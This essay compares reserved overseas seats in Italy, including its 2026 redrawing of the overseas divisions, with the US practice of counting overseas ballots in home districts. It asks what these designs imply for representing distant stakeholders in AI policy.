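# Reserved Seats or Existing Constituencies: Two Ways a Legislature Could Represent Distant Stakeholders in AI

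## Why absent people are represented, and the two basic designs

An Italian citizen living in Buenos Aires and an American citizen living in Berlin can each vote for the legislature of the country they left. The Italian helps elect members of parliament who represent only Italians abroad. Until 2026, those were the members for South America. AISE's *la riforma elettorale è legge* reported that the Italian parliament redrew the overseas constituencies in October of that year. At the next election, the same voter will share deputies with all Italians living outside Europe, and senators with all Italians abroad. Congress has no members specifically for Americans overseas. The American's ballot goes back to the United States, normally to the place where the voter last lived, and officials there count it with the ballots of local residents.

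Many of the decisions legislatures make affect more than the people who elect them. A distant stakeholder is someone affected by those decisions but absent from the ordinary electorate because of place, time or kind of being, such as an emigrant, a person not yet born, or perhaps an animal or an AI system. Of these groups, emigrants are the one for which states have built working forms of representation, so their case is the natural one to study.

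A constituency is the set of voters who together elect one or more members. These voters usually live in one territory, but Italians abroad form a constituency that spans several continents. Apportionment is the rule for how many seats each constituency gets. Under reserved seats, only the members or agents of one defined group may hold certain seats or vote to fill them; writers on emigrants also call this special representation. Under assimilated representation, the group's votes are counted with everyone else's in existing constituencies, and it has no seats of its own. A country that elects its legislature from a single nationwide list, with no districts, does not have to choose between these designs, because votes from abroad join the national total.

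A legislature with reserved seats must decide how many to reserve, and countries have done this in different ways. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, describes several. Mozambique's 1990 constitution set aside two of 250 seats, one for Africa and one for the rest of the world. Portugal gave each of its two overseas districts a second deputy only if at least 55,000 people there voted. Croatia began in 1995 with twelve seats for its diaspora, as many as each of the ten districts at home. After criticism that this was too many, parliament capped the number at six and tied it to turnout. Officials divided the votes cast abroad by the average number of votes per seat inside the country, which produced four seats in 2003.

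Assimilated representation needs no such arithmetic. The *Report on Constituency Delineation and Seat Allocation* says that the British version "spreads the vote without creating any new seats". This design does need a rule for matching each voter to a constituency. According to Bauböck (2007), in *Stakeholder Citizenship and Transnational Political Participation*, voters are usually assigned to their last district of residence, or to their parents' district if they have never lived in the country. Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Latvia and Poland instead assigned all votes from abroad to the capital. Belarus assigned them to districts with below-average turnout. Bauböck calls this arrangement highly manipulable, since whoever assigns the votes can choose which contests they influence.

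### How common each design is

Voting from abroad was rare before the Second World War and is now normal. Van Haute and Kernalegenn (2023), in *Political Parties Abroad. A New Arena for Electoral Politics*, report that 31 countries gave non-resident citizens a vote in 1989 and 149 did in 2019. *Global State of Democracy 2025* (2025), from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, lists 52 of 216 countries as having no provision for it, which leaves 164. That figure somewhat overstates how common the practice is, because some of the 164 admit only diplomats, soldiers or students, and Bangladesh has never implemented its law.

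Reserved seats are much less common. *Evaluating special representation of non-resident citizens* (Umpierrez de Reguero, Bauböck and Wegschaider, 2024) counts 21 countries that have introduced them, some of which later withdrew them. The Cook Islands, for instance, abolished its overseas seat in 2003. Van Haute and Kernalegenn count 16 countries whose emigrants directly elect members in constituencies abroad. By either count, most states that let their emigrants vote reserve no seats for them.

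Bauböck finds that states had three main motives for representing citizens abroad: gratitude after wars, the return of exiles to political life when a dictatorship ended, and, most important, the wish of poorer countries to keep the money and loyalty of people who had left for good. International IDEA adds party advantage, with Hungary and Turkey as examples. Whether states should have done so is a separate question. Some argue that emigrants have earned a say by sending money home. Bauböck's answer, which seems decisive, is that remittances are voluntary and very unequal, so a vote given in return for them would have to be unequal as well.

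### Whether absent citizens should vote at all

The dispute over whether non-residents should vote matters in practice. In Germany's February 2025 election, the party Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht missed the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 10,000 votes. If it had entered, the governing coalition would have lacked the votes to elect a chancellor. *The Right to Vote of Non-Resident Citizens* (2025) opens with that result and argues that we still need to ask whether non-residents should vote, not only how.

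The most generous answer is the all-affected principle, which gives everyone whose interests a decision affects a claim to take part in making it. An example from Bauböck shows its appeal. A government builds a nuclear power plant beside its border. People across the border are not subject to the law that authorises the plant, but they will suffer if it fails, so it seems wrong for them to have no say.

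The principle has no obvious stopping point. Each decision affects a different set of people, so the electorate would have to change from one decision to the next, and somebody would first have to decide who counts as affected. But voters elect a parliament to legislate for years on subjects nobody can list in advance. Bauböck notes that American foreign policy has deeply affected the basic rights of Iraqis, and hardly anyone concludes that Iraqis should vote for Congress.

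A defender of the principle can reply that having a say need not mean voting in general elections. For the power plant, Bauböck himself suggests simultaneous referendums in both countries, with a majority required in each, which would in effect give the neighbours a veto. *Discrepant Electorates* (Caramani and Strijbis 2012) narrows the principle by tying citizenship to how directly a country's policies affect a person and, among emigrants, applies this only to the generation that left. That makes the principle usable, but setting the limit requires a judgement about who is affected enough, which the principle was supposed to supply.

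The case against expatriate voting starts from a different rule. The American political theorist Robert Dahl held that the citizen body of a democracy must include everyone subject to its laws, except transients and people proved incapable of caring for themselves. Claudio López-Guerra applied this rule to emigrants in *Should Expatriates Vote?* (2005). He argued that people who have settled abroad permanently do not live under the laws of the country they left, and so, in words that Bauböck quotes, they "can rightfully be excluded from the citizen body". Residents have a real grievance, because votes from abroad dilute theirs and may leave them with a government they would not have chosen, while the emigrants who helped to choose it escape the consequences.

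López-Guerra did not claim that expatriate voting is impermissible. Dahl's rule would not support that claim, because it covers only who must have a vote, not who else may have one. López-Guerra also made an exception for citizens who are abroad temporarily. They should keep the vote because they will come home and live under laws made in their absence.

One reply is that a state's laws can also bind people abroad. The United States taxes its citizens on income they earn abroad, and some countries conscript emigrants. Americans who campaigned for an overseas vote in the 1970s sent tea bags to members of Congress to protest taxation without representation. But this reply applies only to the few countries that impose such duties, and Bauböck doubts that they should. The stronger reply is that political membership is not strictly territorial. If it were, emigrants would lose their citizenship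 on settling abroad, and immigrants would acquire a new one whether they wanted it or not. Few people accept either result. Bauböck concedes that this does not establish a right to vote, because a state could let its emigrants keep their passports and the right to return without letting them vote.

Bauböck's own proposal, the stakeholder principle, is meant to close that gap. It gives people a claim to take part in a country's decisions if the circumstances of their lives link their future well-being to that country's flourishing. The evidence for this link has to be biographical, such as having been born or having lived there, or having a parent or spouse who is a citizen; feeling attached is not enough. Bauböck concludes that a country may let the generation that left vote but doesn't have to, and that it should not let people born abroad vote unless they have since lived there. That would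 exclude never-resided voters, American citizens who have never lived in the United States but whom many states allow to vote through a parent's former address.

The weakness of the principle is that people can have larger or smaller stakes but must either have the vote or not, so every country has to draw a line somewhere. Bauböck reports that in 2007 citizens of New Zealand lost the vote after three years abroad, Canadians after five, Australians after six and Britons after fifteen. The principle is compatible with all four limits, so it gives a legislature limited help, though it does rule out a vote for every passport holder regardless of how many generations ago the family left.

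### What the arguments imply for design

If López-Guerra is right, the emigrants with the best claim to representation are those who will return, and assimilated representation suits them well. A student from Ohio who spends a year in Berlin, for example, votes with the people she will live among again. Assimilated representation suits permanent emigrants less well, because their former constituency may be the part of the country they now know least about.

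The all-affected principle supports giving people power over the particular decisions that affect them. The philosopher Chaim Gans suggested to Bauböck that a diaspora might elect special delegates who could vote only on laws that affect its interest in the national culture. This would require reserved seats, because a member elected by residents and emigrants together cannot abstain on behalf of only some of those voters. Bauböck finds the idea too restrictive, since emigrants also care about family at home and their own possible return. Someone would also have to decide which bills the delegates could vote on.

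The stakeholder principle suggests that if a stake can be partial, perhaps representation can be too. A legislature with reserved seats can give emigrants' votes less weight than residents' by assigning emigrants fewer seats per person. It cannot do so under assimilated representation, where emigrants vote in existing constituencies and their ballots count the same as those of residents there. The *Report on Constituency Delineation and Seat Allocation* would give states wide latitude over the number of overseas seats, partly because the exact number of citizens abroad is unknown and partly because many of them have weak links to the country or little interest in its politics. These reasons support giving emigrants fewer seats per person but do not require it. The ordinary rule of equal suffrage weighs against doing so, since many residents also take no interest in politics and no democracy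 discounts their votes for that reason.

Some countries have a more pressing reason for a discount. In 2004 Hungary, with 10 million people, held a referendum on offering dual citizenship to as many as 3.5 million ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring states, and opponents feared that voting rights would follow. The proposal failed because turnout was too low. A fixed number of seats would limit the influence of an electorate of that size, and reserved seats may be easiest to defend when they serve this purpose. Umpierrez de Reguero and colleagues think the case for special representation of emigrants is generally weak, but they see fewer problems when only the first generation may vote, or when the seats limit the influence of non-residents who make up a large share of all voters.

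### The question for AI policy

When a legislature decides what tests a company must run before releasing an AI system, the decision affects more than the legislature's own voters. The system may be in use abroad within days. People not yet born will live with any effects the decision has on work, security and the distribution of power. AI may affect animals through farming and research, and AI systems themselves may turn out to have interests. Could either design represent any of these groups in the bodies that make AI policy?

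López-Guerra makes an exception for temporary absentees because they will one day live under laws made while they were away. The same is true of future residents who are not yet born, which lends some support to representing them. But unlike a student in Berlin, they cannot fill in a ballot. Emigrants have four things that make both designs work, and other distant stakeholders may lack some or all of them.

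1. Someone can count them. Apportionment needs a number, even a rough one. The number is rough for emigrants as well, since the international figures on migrants include children and people who have given up their citizenship.
2. They can say what they want. Emigrants write to members, join parties and disagree with one another in public, so a representative who misreads them will hear about it.
3. They can vote. Many do not: in 2006 about 42% of the 2.7 million eligible Italians abroad took part, which Bauböck describes as high for an external election. Others face prohibitive obstacles. India requires most of its emigrants to vote in person at home, and only 2,958 travelled back for the 2024 election, International IDEA reports.
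4. They can remove a representative. This takes a further election and enough knowledge of the member to judge the record. Fabio Porta, a deputy whom Italians abroad elected, complains in AISE's *legge elettorale/ porta (pd)* that the new, larger divisions will put members further from their voters and make candidates harder to know.

Assimilated representation, which gives absent people votes in existing constituencies, does nothing for a group that cannot vote. A reserved seat can still represent such a group, because someone else can choose its occupant. International IDEA notes that some countries may appoint the members for their citizens abroad, and the ACE Project describes twelve French senators whom an elected council of the French abroad chose on emigrants' behalf. A seat for future people, animals or perhaps AI systems would have to go to a proxy representative, a person who speaks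 or votes for beings who can neither choose nor remove that person. A proxy for people born in 2100 would answer to whoever made the appointment, whereas the French senators at least answered to a council that emigrants had elected.

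## How Italy's reserved seats for citizens abroad work

Article 48 of the Italian constitution creates an overseas constituency for both houses of parliament, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. Most of the working rules come from an ordinary statute, Law 459, *Norme per l'esercizio del diritto di voto dei cittadini italiani residenti all'estero* (2001). Italians abroad first elected members under it in 2006, when their seats decided which side controlled the Senate. Changing the number of overseas seats takes a constitutional amendment, but parliament can redraw the areas that fill them by a simple majority, as it did in 2026.

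### From the registry to the count

A registry called AIRE lists Italians who live abroad. According to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *National elections and referendums*, citizens in AIRE who are at least 18 and on the electoral rolls vote in the overseas constituency for both houses and in national referendums, but not for regional or municipal councils. They do not have to apply for a ballot. Because they need never have lived in Italy, the registry includes many people born in Argentina or Brazil to families that left generations ago. A 2025 citizenship law will slow the growth of this group.

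The AIRE registry supplies both the addresses for the ballots and the counts that decide how many deputies each part of the world gets, so errors in it can affect both the delivery of ballots and the division of seats. According to a document of the Senato della Repubblica, the upper house, Law 459 required the government to merge AIRE with the separate files that consulates keep and to draw up the electoral rolls from the result.

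People who are abroad for at least three months for work, study or medical treatment can opt to vote by post in a single election if they tell their home municipality at least 32 days beforehand. Even López-Guerra accepts these temporary absentees' claim to vote. But an Italian student in Berlin who votes this way helps elect the members for Italians abroad, not the members for the town she will return to.

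The consulate posts each voter the ballot papers and instructions. Anyone who has received nothing by the fourteenth day before polling day can go to the consulate for a duplicate. A citizen missing from the rolls can still vote if the request arrives by the eleventh day before polling day and the Italian municipality confirms that nothing bars them from voting. The voter seals the ballots in one envelope and puts it inside a prepaid one with a stub from the electoral certificate. The stub records who has voted, and the sealed inner envelope keeps the vote secret. Envelopes must reach the consulate by 4 p.m. on the Thursday before polling day, and the consulate then sends them to Italy for counting.

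Because nobody watches postal voters fill in their ballots, the law relies on prohibitions. Voters must look after their voting papers themselves and may not give them to anyone else. According to Comites Spagna's *MODALITA’ DI VOTO ALL’ESTERO PER CORRISPONDENZA*, a guide from a committee of Italians in Spain, certain penalties double when the offence involves a postal vote.

Italy does not run a postal vote in countries with which it has no diplomatic relations, or where it cannot ensure a free and secret vote. Italians who live there must travel to Italy to vote, and the state refunds 75% of the fare.

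Other voters abroad may choose to vote in Italy. They must notify the consulate by 31 December of the year before parliament's term ends, or within ten days of an early election being called. They pay for the journey themselves, apart from discounts on travel within Italy, and vote in the constituency that contains their municipality. Italy thus has a small system of assimilated representation alongside its reserved seats.

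The Senate bill *Modifiche alla legge 27 dicembre 2001, n. 459* (Durnwalder, 2022) would have allowed Italians abroad to vote by post for candidates in their home constituency, without making that trip. It would have let each emigrant choose between this and voting for the reserved overseas seats. Since the constitution fixes the number of overseas seats, every emigrant who chose the home constituency would have left fewer voters to elect the same number of overseas members.

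### Who may stand, and how votes become seats

Until the 2026 reform, parties presented separate lists of candidates in each overseas division. A voter chooses a list and may also name preferred candidates on it. Officials divide the division's valid votes by its number of seats to get a quota. Each list wins one seat for every full quota of votes it receives, and any remaining seats go to the lists with the largest remainders. Within a list, the candidates with the most preference votes take the seats. In a division with only one seat, no list can normally reach the quota, so the seat goes to the list with the most votes.

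Candidates who live abroad must stand in the division where they live. The Local's *How does Italy’s overseas constituencies system work in elections?* reports that Giorgia Meloni chose Emerson Fittipaldi, a former Formula One driver, to run for the Senate in South America. Fittipaldi moved his official residence from Miami to São Paulo in August 2022, just before the election, and lost. Since 2017 the law has also let people who live in Italy stand in one overseas division, so the holder of one of these seats need not live abroad, although only citizens registered or staying abroad can vote to fill it.

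### How much of parliament the seats make up

At first, Italians abroad elected 12 of 630 deputies and six of 315 senators. In a September 2020 referendum, voters approved a constitutional amendment that shrank both houses, and since the 2022 election Italians abroad have elected eight of 400 deputies and four of 200 senators. Their share of each house barely changed, from 1.9% to 2%. According to The Local, they make up roughly 9% of all citizens, which would give them about 36 deputies if seats were allocated in proportion to citizens.

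Eight of the 400 seats are reserved for citizens abroad. Article 56 of the constitution, which International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* reproduces, apportions the other 392 among the constituencies at home by number of inhabitants. Because both totals are fixed, emigration doesn't reduce the number of seats at home or increase the number abroad. The population abroad doubled between 2003 and 2022, to around six million, while its seats in the two houses together fell from 18 to 12.

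GLOBALCIT's *Changes to representation of citizens in the Italian Parliament* gives the electorate for the 2020 referendum as 46.5 million voters in Italy and 4.5 million abroad. That makes about 119,000 voters for each domestic deputy and 563,000 for each overseas one, so a vote abroad had a little over a fifth of the weight of a vote at home. (GLOBALCIT itself compares 143,000 with 560,000, but the smaller figure appears to count all citizens and the larger one only voters.)

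Italy's fixed number of overseas deputies is low whether one counts people or ballots, but the gap looks smaller with ballots. Turnout in that referendum was 53.8% in Italy and 23.3% abroad, or about 64,000 ballots per domestic deputy and 131,000 per overseas deputy. At the 2020 turnout, Croatia's 2003 formula would have given Italians abroad about 16 deputies without its cap of six.

### Dividing the seats among four areas

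Law 459 split the overseas constituency into four divisions: Europe, including all of Russia and Turkey; South America; North and Central America; and Africa, Asia, Oceania and Antarctica. The law guaranteed each division one deputy and one senator. It distributed the remaining seats in proportion to the number of Italian citizens living in each division, first by whole quotas and then by largest remainders. According to the Senate document on the law, the guarantee was meant to ensure that communities on each continent were effectively represented in parliament.

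About 55% of Italians abroad live in Europe, 31% in South America, 8.7% in North and Central America, and 5.3% in Africa, Asia, Oceania and Antarctica, according to Il Post's *Come la destra vorrebbe cambiare il voto dall'estero* (2026).

1. Each division takes one deputy, which leaves four of the eight.
2. With four seats to share, a quota is a quarter of all Italians abroad, or 25%.
3. Europe's 55% contains two whole quotas, with 5 points left over. South America's 31% contains one, with 6 points left over. The other two divisions do not reach a quota, so their remainders are 8.7 and 5.3.
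4. Three of the four seats have now gone. The last goes to the largest remainder, which belongs to North and Central America.
5. With the guaranteed seats added back, Europe has three deputies, South America two, North and Central America two, and Africa, Asia, Oceania and Antarctica one.

With the original 12 deputies, the same shares would have given Europe five, South America four, and the two small divisions two and one. The 2020 cut therefore took two deputies each from Europe and South America and none from the small divisions. It also left only four senators, one for each division, so no Senate seats remained to distribute by population. Europe elected one senator, the same number as the division covering Africa, Asia, Oceania and Antarctica, although Europe had ten times as many Italians.

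### The law of October 2026

The reform that ended this arrangement was mainly about elections in Italy. It gives 70 extra deputies and 35 extra senators to the list or coalition that comes first with at least 42% of the vote in both houses. The governing majority proposed the overseas provision late, as an amendment on 13 July 2026. AISE's *è europa* reports that the Chamber adopted it two days later by 203 votes to 113, after rejecting eight changes proposed by the opposition Democratic Party.

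In the Senate, the opposition tried to delete the provision, by then Article 6 of the bill, or at least delay its effect until the second parliament after the current one. The majority rejected both proposals. The Chamber gave final approval on 8 October, by 227 votes to 164 in a secret ballot, and President Sergio Mattarella promulgated the law the next day, as Sky TG24's *Mattarella ha promulgato la legge elettorale* (2026) reports. It is now Law 180 of 2026 and has been in force since 24 October, according to Zazoom's *In vigore la nuova legge elettorale* (2026).

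AISE confirms that the final law keeps the overseas provision, with two divisions for the Chamber (Europe and the rest of the world) and one for the Senate. The number of overseas seats has not changed.

A network of lawyers, scholars and associations has filed 25 court challenges to the law, but none of its six announced objections concerns the overseas divisions. Sky TG24's *Legge elettorale, al via macchina ricorsi* (2026) lists the objections, which include the size of the seat bonus and the number of signatures that new parties need. Ottopagine's *Legge elettorale, 25 ricorsi nei tribunali* (2026) gives the hearing dates, which run from 16 December 2026 in Trento to 24 February 2027 in Reggio Calabria. These courts cannot strike down the law, but any of them can refer it to the Constitutional Court.

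The seat bonus also affects Italians abroad. Italian Network's *ITALIANI ALL'ESTERO* (2026) reports that Francesco Giacobbe, the Democratic Party senator for Africa, Asia, Oceania and Antarctica, objected in committee that the reform leaves emigrants' votes out of the national count. Those votes cannot help a coalition reach 42% or keep it below that figure. The version the Chamber passed in July also caps the winner at 220 deputies, not counting any it wins abroad (Senato della Repubblica, *Disposizioni in materia di elezioni della Camera dei deputati e del Senato*, 2026). Because their seats are separate, emigrants have no say in who wins the bonus, which is worth almost nine times as many deputies as they elect.

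### What the new divisions do to vote weight

The July text still guarantees one deputy to each remaining division, which leaves six seats to share and makes a quota 16.7%. Europe's 55% fills three quotas, with 5 points left over. The rest of the world's 45% fills two, with 11.7 points left over, and this larger remainder earns it the last seat. Each division therefore gets four deputies. The law does not fix that split, so Europe would gain a fifth deputy if its share rose above about 58%.

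Il Post gives 1.8 million voters for South America, about 500,000 for North and Central America, and about 300,000 for Africa, Asia, Oceania and Antarctica. These figures match the shares of residents so closely that they almost certainly include children. They imply a total of about 5.8 million people, including 3.2 million in Europe.

| Area | Italian residents | Deputies before | Residents per deputy before | Deputies after | Residents per deputy after |
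|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 3.2 million | 3 | 1,070,000 | 4 | 800,000 |
| South America | 1.8 million | 2 | 900,000 | shared | – |
| North and Central America | 0.5 million | 2 | 250,000 | shared | – |
| Africa, Asia, Oceania and Antarctica | 0.3 million | 1 | 300,000 | shared | – |
| All areas outside Europe | 2.6 million | 5 | 520,000 | 4 | 650,000 |

Under the old rule, an Italian in Canada had more than four times the vote weight of one in Germany. Even the Italian in Canada had less weight than a resident of Italy, where there are roughly 150,000 inhabitants per deputy. Under the new rule, a voter outside Europe has about 1.2 times the weight of a voter in Europe. The reform did not change the average for Italians abroad, which is about 725,000 residents per deputy.

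### Equal votes or a member of one's own

Rossi, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, defended the change by arguing that "non c'è uguaglianza del voto" (there is no equality of the vote), AISE reports, because the number of members in each division did not match the number of residents. Rossi blamed the cut in seats, which had in practice turned proportional contests into single-seat ones.

The arithmetic supports Rossi on both points. Calculated with today's shares, the largest gap in vote weight between divisions was about 2.5 to one with 12 deputies and grew to 4.2 to one with eight. All four Senate contests became winner-take-all. In 2022 the Democratic Party won three of the four seats with what Il Post calculates was 34% of the overseas Senate vote.

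The members who represent the small divisions reply that their voters will now have no one to represent them. Nicola Carè, the Democratic Party deputy for Africa, Asia, Oceania and Antarctica, told Il Globo, an Italian newspaper in Australia, that the reform is "a genuine distortion of democratic representation". He argued that an Italian in Australia will compete with millions of voters on several continents in a single district and have no member with a link to the region.

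About 69% of Italians outside Europe live in South America, 19% in North and Central America, and 12% in Africa, Asia and Oceania. With four seats, a quota is 25% of the vote. Italians in North and Central America might win a seat on a remainder if they all backed one list, but those in Africa, Asia and Oceania would be unlikely to. Preference votes also help South Americans, who can usually lift their own candidates to the top of any party's list. Il Post expects South America to choose at least three of the four deputies, and thinks Italians in the other areas will very probably have none.

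Giacobbe compared the change to making Italy a single national constituency, in which small regions such as Molise and Basilicata might elect nobody. The comparison is fair, because Molise has about as many inhabitants as there are Italians in Africa, Asia and Oceania, and the constitution guarantees it two senators. Italy accepts unequal votes at home so that small regions have their own members, and Rossi's principle would also count against that.

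But Molise is a region with its own government, and its people share roads, hospitals and a labour market. Italians in Johannesburg, Tokyo and Melbourne share little except that they live far from Italy. Their division already covered four continents, and The Local notes that some people regard the overseas members as largely symbolic for this reason. After the Senate vote, Giacobbe complained, in a statement carried by Italian Network's *ITALIANI ALL'ESTERO -L.ELETTORALE -SEN.GIACOBBE (PD/ESTERO)* (2026), that a "senatore del mondo" (senator of the world) could never know all the communities. That is true, but a senator for Africa, Asia, Oceania and Antarctica was not much better placed to know all the communities there.

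Parliament could have reduced the inequality in the Chamber without merging any divisions. Under the old rule, each division got one guaranteed deputy on top of its proportional share. If each had instead got its proportional share with a minimum of one deputy, the eight seats would have gone four to Europe, two to South America and one to each of the other two divisions. The largest gap in vote weight would have fallen from 4.2:1 to 2.9:1. No such compromise was possible in the Senate, because four seats cannot both follow population and give each of four areas a member. Rossi's case is therefore strong for the Senate and weaker for the Chamber.

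Carè also argues that the reform is unconstitutional because Article 48 protects effective representation, not merely the right to receive and return a ballot. Article 48 requires the law to make the vote of citizens abroad effective, but it leaves the criteria for assigning their seats to ordinary law, and neither it nor Article 56 mentions divisions. Giacobbe has promised to seek a ruling from the Constitutional Court if necessary.

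### What the new rules would have done in 2022

Carè accuses the centre-right of rewriting the rules because it had failed to win over voters in some overseas regions. Il Post recalculated the 2022 Chamber result abroad by applying the new divisions to the same votes.

| Party or coalition | Deputies elected in 2022 | Deputies under the new divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party | 4 | 2 |
| Right-wing coalition | 2 | 2 |
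| MAIE, a centrist party of Italians abroad | 1 | 1 |
| Five Star Movement | 1 | 1 |
| Greens and Left Alliance | 0 | 1 |
| USEI, a centre-right party of Italian Argentines | 0 | 1 |

The right-wing coalition gains no deputy of its own, though USEI might well have voted with it. The main change is that the Democratic Party loses half its deputies. It had won four of the eight seats with 28% of the vote, because it did well in divisions with only one or two seats. Four-seat divisions give smaller parties a better chance, so the reform makes the overseas seats more proportional between parties, but it also removes the guarantee for small communities.

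In the Senate, a single worldwide division would have helped the right. The Democratic Party won 34% of the overseas vote in 2022, the right-wing coalition 27%, MAIE 13% and the Five Star Movement 9.4%. Il Post concludes that the right would have won at least one seat instead of none. If the quota is 25%, the Democratic Party and the right each win a seat outright, and MAIE takes the third with the largest remainder. The last seat goes to either the Five Star Movement or the Democratic Party, but the rounded percentages are too close to show which. Across both houses, the Democratic Party would have had three or four overseas members instead of seven.

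These figures assume that parties would have run the same lists and people would have voted the same way, which is unlikely, since parties adapt to new divisions. Giacobbe told the majority that it had miscalculated if it hoped to gain seats by redrawing the map. Even so, the party that led the opposition to the change loses most in the recalculation, and the majority insisted that the change apply from the next election.

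### Turnout and fraud

Turnout among eligible Italians abroad fell from 42% in 2006 to 27% in 2022, the lowest in any general election since the system began and 3.4 points below 2018. Consulates send every registered voter a ballot, so having to apply for one cannot be the reason. Out-of-date addresses probably explain part of the low turnout, and the weak ties of people whose families left Italy long ago may also contribute, but it is impossible to tell from turnout figures alone how much each matters.

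Low turnout also makes fraud easier. Most of the ballots consulates send out never come back, and a person who gets hold of unused ones can fill them in. In 2018 Adriano Cario won a Senate seat in South America for USEI. Handwriting analysis later showed that one person had filled in multiple ballots for Cario, who lost the seat in 2021, more than three years into a five-year term.

An earlier case involved Nicola Di Girolamo, who entered the Senate in 2008 as a member for Europe. Prosecutors alleged that a clan of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, had collected blank ballots from Italians in Germany and filled them in for Di Girolamo, who had also falsely claimed to live in Belgium so that he could stand. He resigned in 2010.

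The July text of the reform contains several measures against such fraud. Voters must return a signed stub with the ballot, and the stub carries a machine-readable code that identifies the voter. Officials must void a ballot if the stub is unsigned, if the envelope contains more than one stub, or if the voter has already voted. Consulates must publish how many envelopes they receive and how many they forward to Italy. For 2027 only, they must also send ballots by registered post or an equally reliable method wherever they can, at a cost of €21 million. AISE reports that the final law leaves further security rules to a regulation.

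The code should stop a voter from being counted twice. It would do less against the methods that prosecutors and handwriting experts described in the two Senate cases. Someone who has collected other people's ballots can also sign the stubs, and the July text does not give officials a specimen signature to check them against. Registered post is more useful because it makes ballots harder to intercept on the way to the voter, but the requirement to use it ends after 2027, and it cannot stop a voter from willingly handing over a ballot.

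Another proposal, Senate bill 646, would replace postal voting with electronic voting to eliminate the irregularities of earlier elections, according to the Senato della Repubblica text. It would also redraw the divisions and change how seats are allotted to them.

### When voters abroad backed fewer seats

In December 2016, Italy held a referendum on a constitutional reform proposed by Matteo Renzi's government. Almost 60% of all voters rejected it, but 65% of those voting abroad supported it, even though Italians overseas would no longer have elected senators. The Local presents the referendum as a vote on whether emigrants should lose their Senate seats, and the result as ironic.

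That description is too narrow. The reform would have replaced the elected Senate with a much weaker body, made up mostly of regional councillors and mayors. Voters in Italy would also have lost their directly elected senators, and Italians abroad would have kept their deputies. An Italian in Zurich could have voted yes to make Italy easier to govern, without thinking about the overseas seats.

Voters abroad also approved the 2020 amendment, which cut their own seats by a third, though fewer than one in four of them voted. Neither referendum was about the overseas seats alone, so the results do not prove that emigrants place little value on having their own members. But both times, most of those who voted supported the reform even though they stood to lose seats.

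## How the United States counts overseas votes in home states

Italy keeps a registry of its citizens abroad and mails a ballot to every voter on it. The United States has no such registry, so Americans abroad must request a ballot from election officials where they last lived. For example, a woman who moves from Buffalo, New York, to Madrid and wants to vote for Congress must request her ballot from officials in Buffalo.

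Until the 1970s, whether an American civilian living abroad could vote depended on state law. Many states held that civilians who settled abroad were no longer residents and so could not vote. After a campaign that sent tea bags to members of Congress, Congress passed the Overseas Citizens Voting Rights Act of 1975, which President Gerald Ford signed on 2 January 1976. It required states to let former residents living abroad vote in federal elections, even if they no longer had a home in the state and did not know whether they would return. In 1986 Congress combined it with an older law for soldiers and their families to create the Uniformed and Overseas Citizens Absentee Voting Act (UOCAVA).

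### One ballot from Madrid to Buffalo

UOCAVA covers civilians living outside the United States who would otherwise be qualified to vote in the last place they were domiciled before leaving. For the woman in Madrid, that place is Buffalo. Her last address there is her voting residence, which determines where officials count her vote, even if she doesn't own the property or someone else lives there now. If New York redraws its congressional districts, her vote counts in whichever district then contains that address.

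She registers and requests a ballot with a single form, the Federal Post Card Application. Every state accepts it, according to the Federal Voting Assistance Program's *Overseas Citizen Population Analysis*, an official study of the 2024 election. The program is a Defense Department office that helps civilians abroad as well as soldiers. On the form, she states whether she intends to return to the United States or is uncertain. She sends it to the election office for her old address, not to an embassy.

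UOCAVA guarantees her a vote only in federal elections, for president and vice president, the Senate, and the House of Representatives. State law decides whether she can also vote for governor, mayor or school board. Most states let voters covered by UOCAVA vote in state and local elections too (Democracy Docket, *Trump administration makes it harder for some overseas voters*, 2026). New York sends a full ballot to residents who are away temporarily and a federal ballot to those who have left for good. Italy doesn't send its citizens abroad ballots for regional or municipal elections, so they must travel home to vote in those.

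Time is the main practical difficulty, because the application, the blank ballot and the completed ballot may each have to cross an ocean. According to the Federal Voting Assistance Program, before 2009, 25 states and the District of Columbia sent ballots too late for voters abroad to return them in time. Congress then required states to send ballots at least 45 days before a federal election to everyone who has applied by then, and to offer blank ballots electronically. Voters whose ballots still do not arrive can use a federal write-in ballot.

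States set the other deadlines and can change them, so two Americans living in Madrid may have different deadlines if they left different states. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 that moved the last day for requesting a ballot from seven days before an election to ten, according to Voting Rights Lab's *150 Years of Military and Overseas Voting Now Under Threat* (2025). States can also change other voting rules, as Ohio did in 2023 when it repealed one that had let officials correct a common mistake on ballot envelopes.

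If her ballot reaches Buffalo in time, officials add it to the totals for her old congressional district and for New York, with the same weight as a local ballot.

### How many Americans abroad vote

The Federal Voting Assistance Program estimates that 3.3 million US citizens lived abroad in 2024 and that 2.2 million of them were old enough to vote. State and local records show 247,295 votes from people with foreign addresses, which makes turnout 11.0%.

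The number of votes comes from records, but the number of citizens is estimated with a statistical model. Some foreign governments count the Americans in their countries, usually every five or ten years, using different methods such as a census or a register of migrants. The program needs the number of US citizens, but some governments count people born in the United States instead. The program makes these figures comparable in four steps.

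1. It models how the foreign counts vary with the method used, with the group counted, and with facts about each country, such as its distance from the United States and how much the two trade. US records also help, including the number of people in each country who report foreign income to the tax authorities or receive American pensions.
2. It uses several such models to predict how many US citizens each government would have found if it had held a census in 2024, and averages the predictions.
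3. It estimates in a similar way what share of those citizens are at least 18.
4. It adds up the results for 186 countries.

Earlier official reports gave larger populations. An older estimate of about 2.9 million voting-age citizens still appears in the press, for instance in a caption in *Nebraska Supreme Court upholds voting for citizens abroad* (Hausmann, 2026). The program revises its figures for past years when it updates its model, and it now estimates 2.1 million for 2020. That revision alone raised estimated turnout for 2020 from the 7.8% first reported to 10.5%. The State Department's widely quoted figure of nine million came from estimates that consulates make to plan for emergencies, not to measure an electorate.

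Any comparison of turnout over time should therefore use a single edition of the study. In the latest edition, turnout was 9.6% in 2016, 10.5% in 2020 and 11.0% in 2024, all presidential election years. It was lower in 2018 (6.2%) and 2022 (4.3%), when the only federal races were for Congress.

The study compares the 11.0% with turnout of 76.1% among citizens at home, a gap of 65 points. This overstates the difference, because the domestic figure comes from a survey in which people report their own voting, and the figure excludes those who did not answer. The Census Bureau counts those people as non-voters and gets 65.3%, which still leaves a gap of more than 50 points.

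### What keeps them from voting

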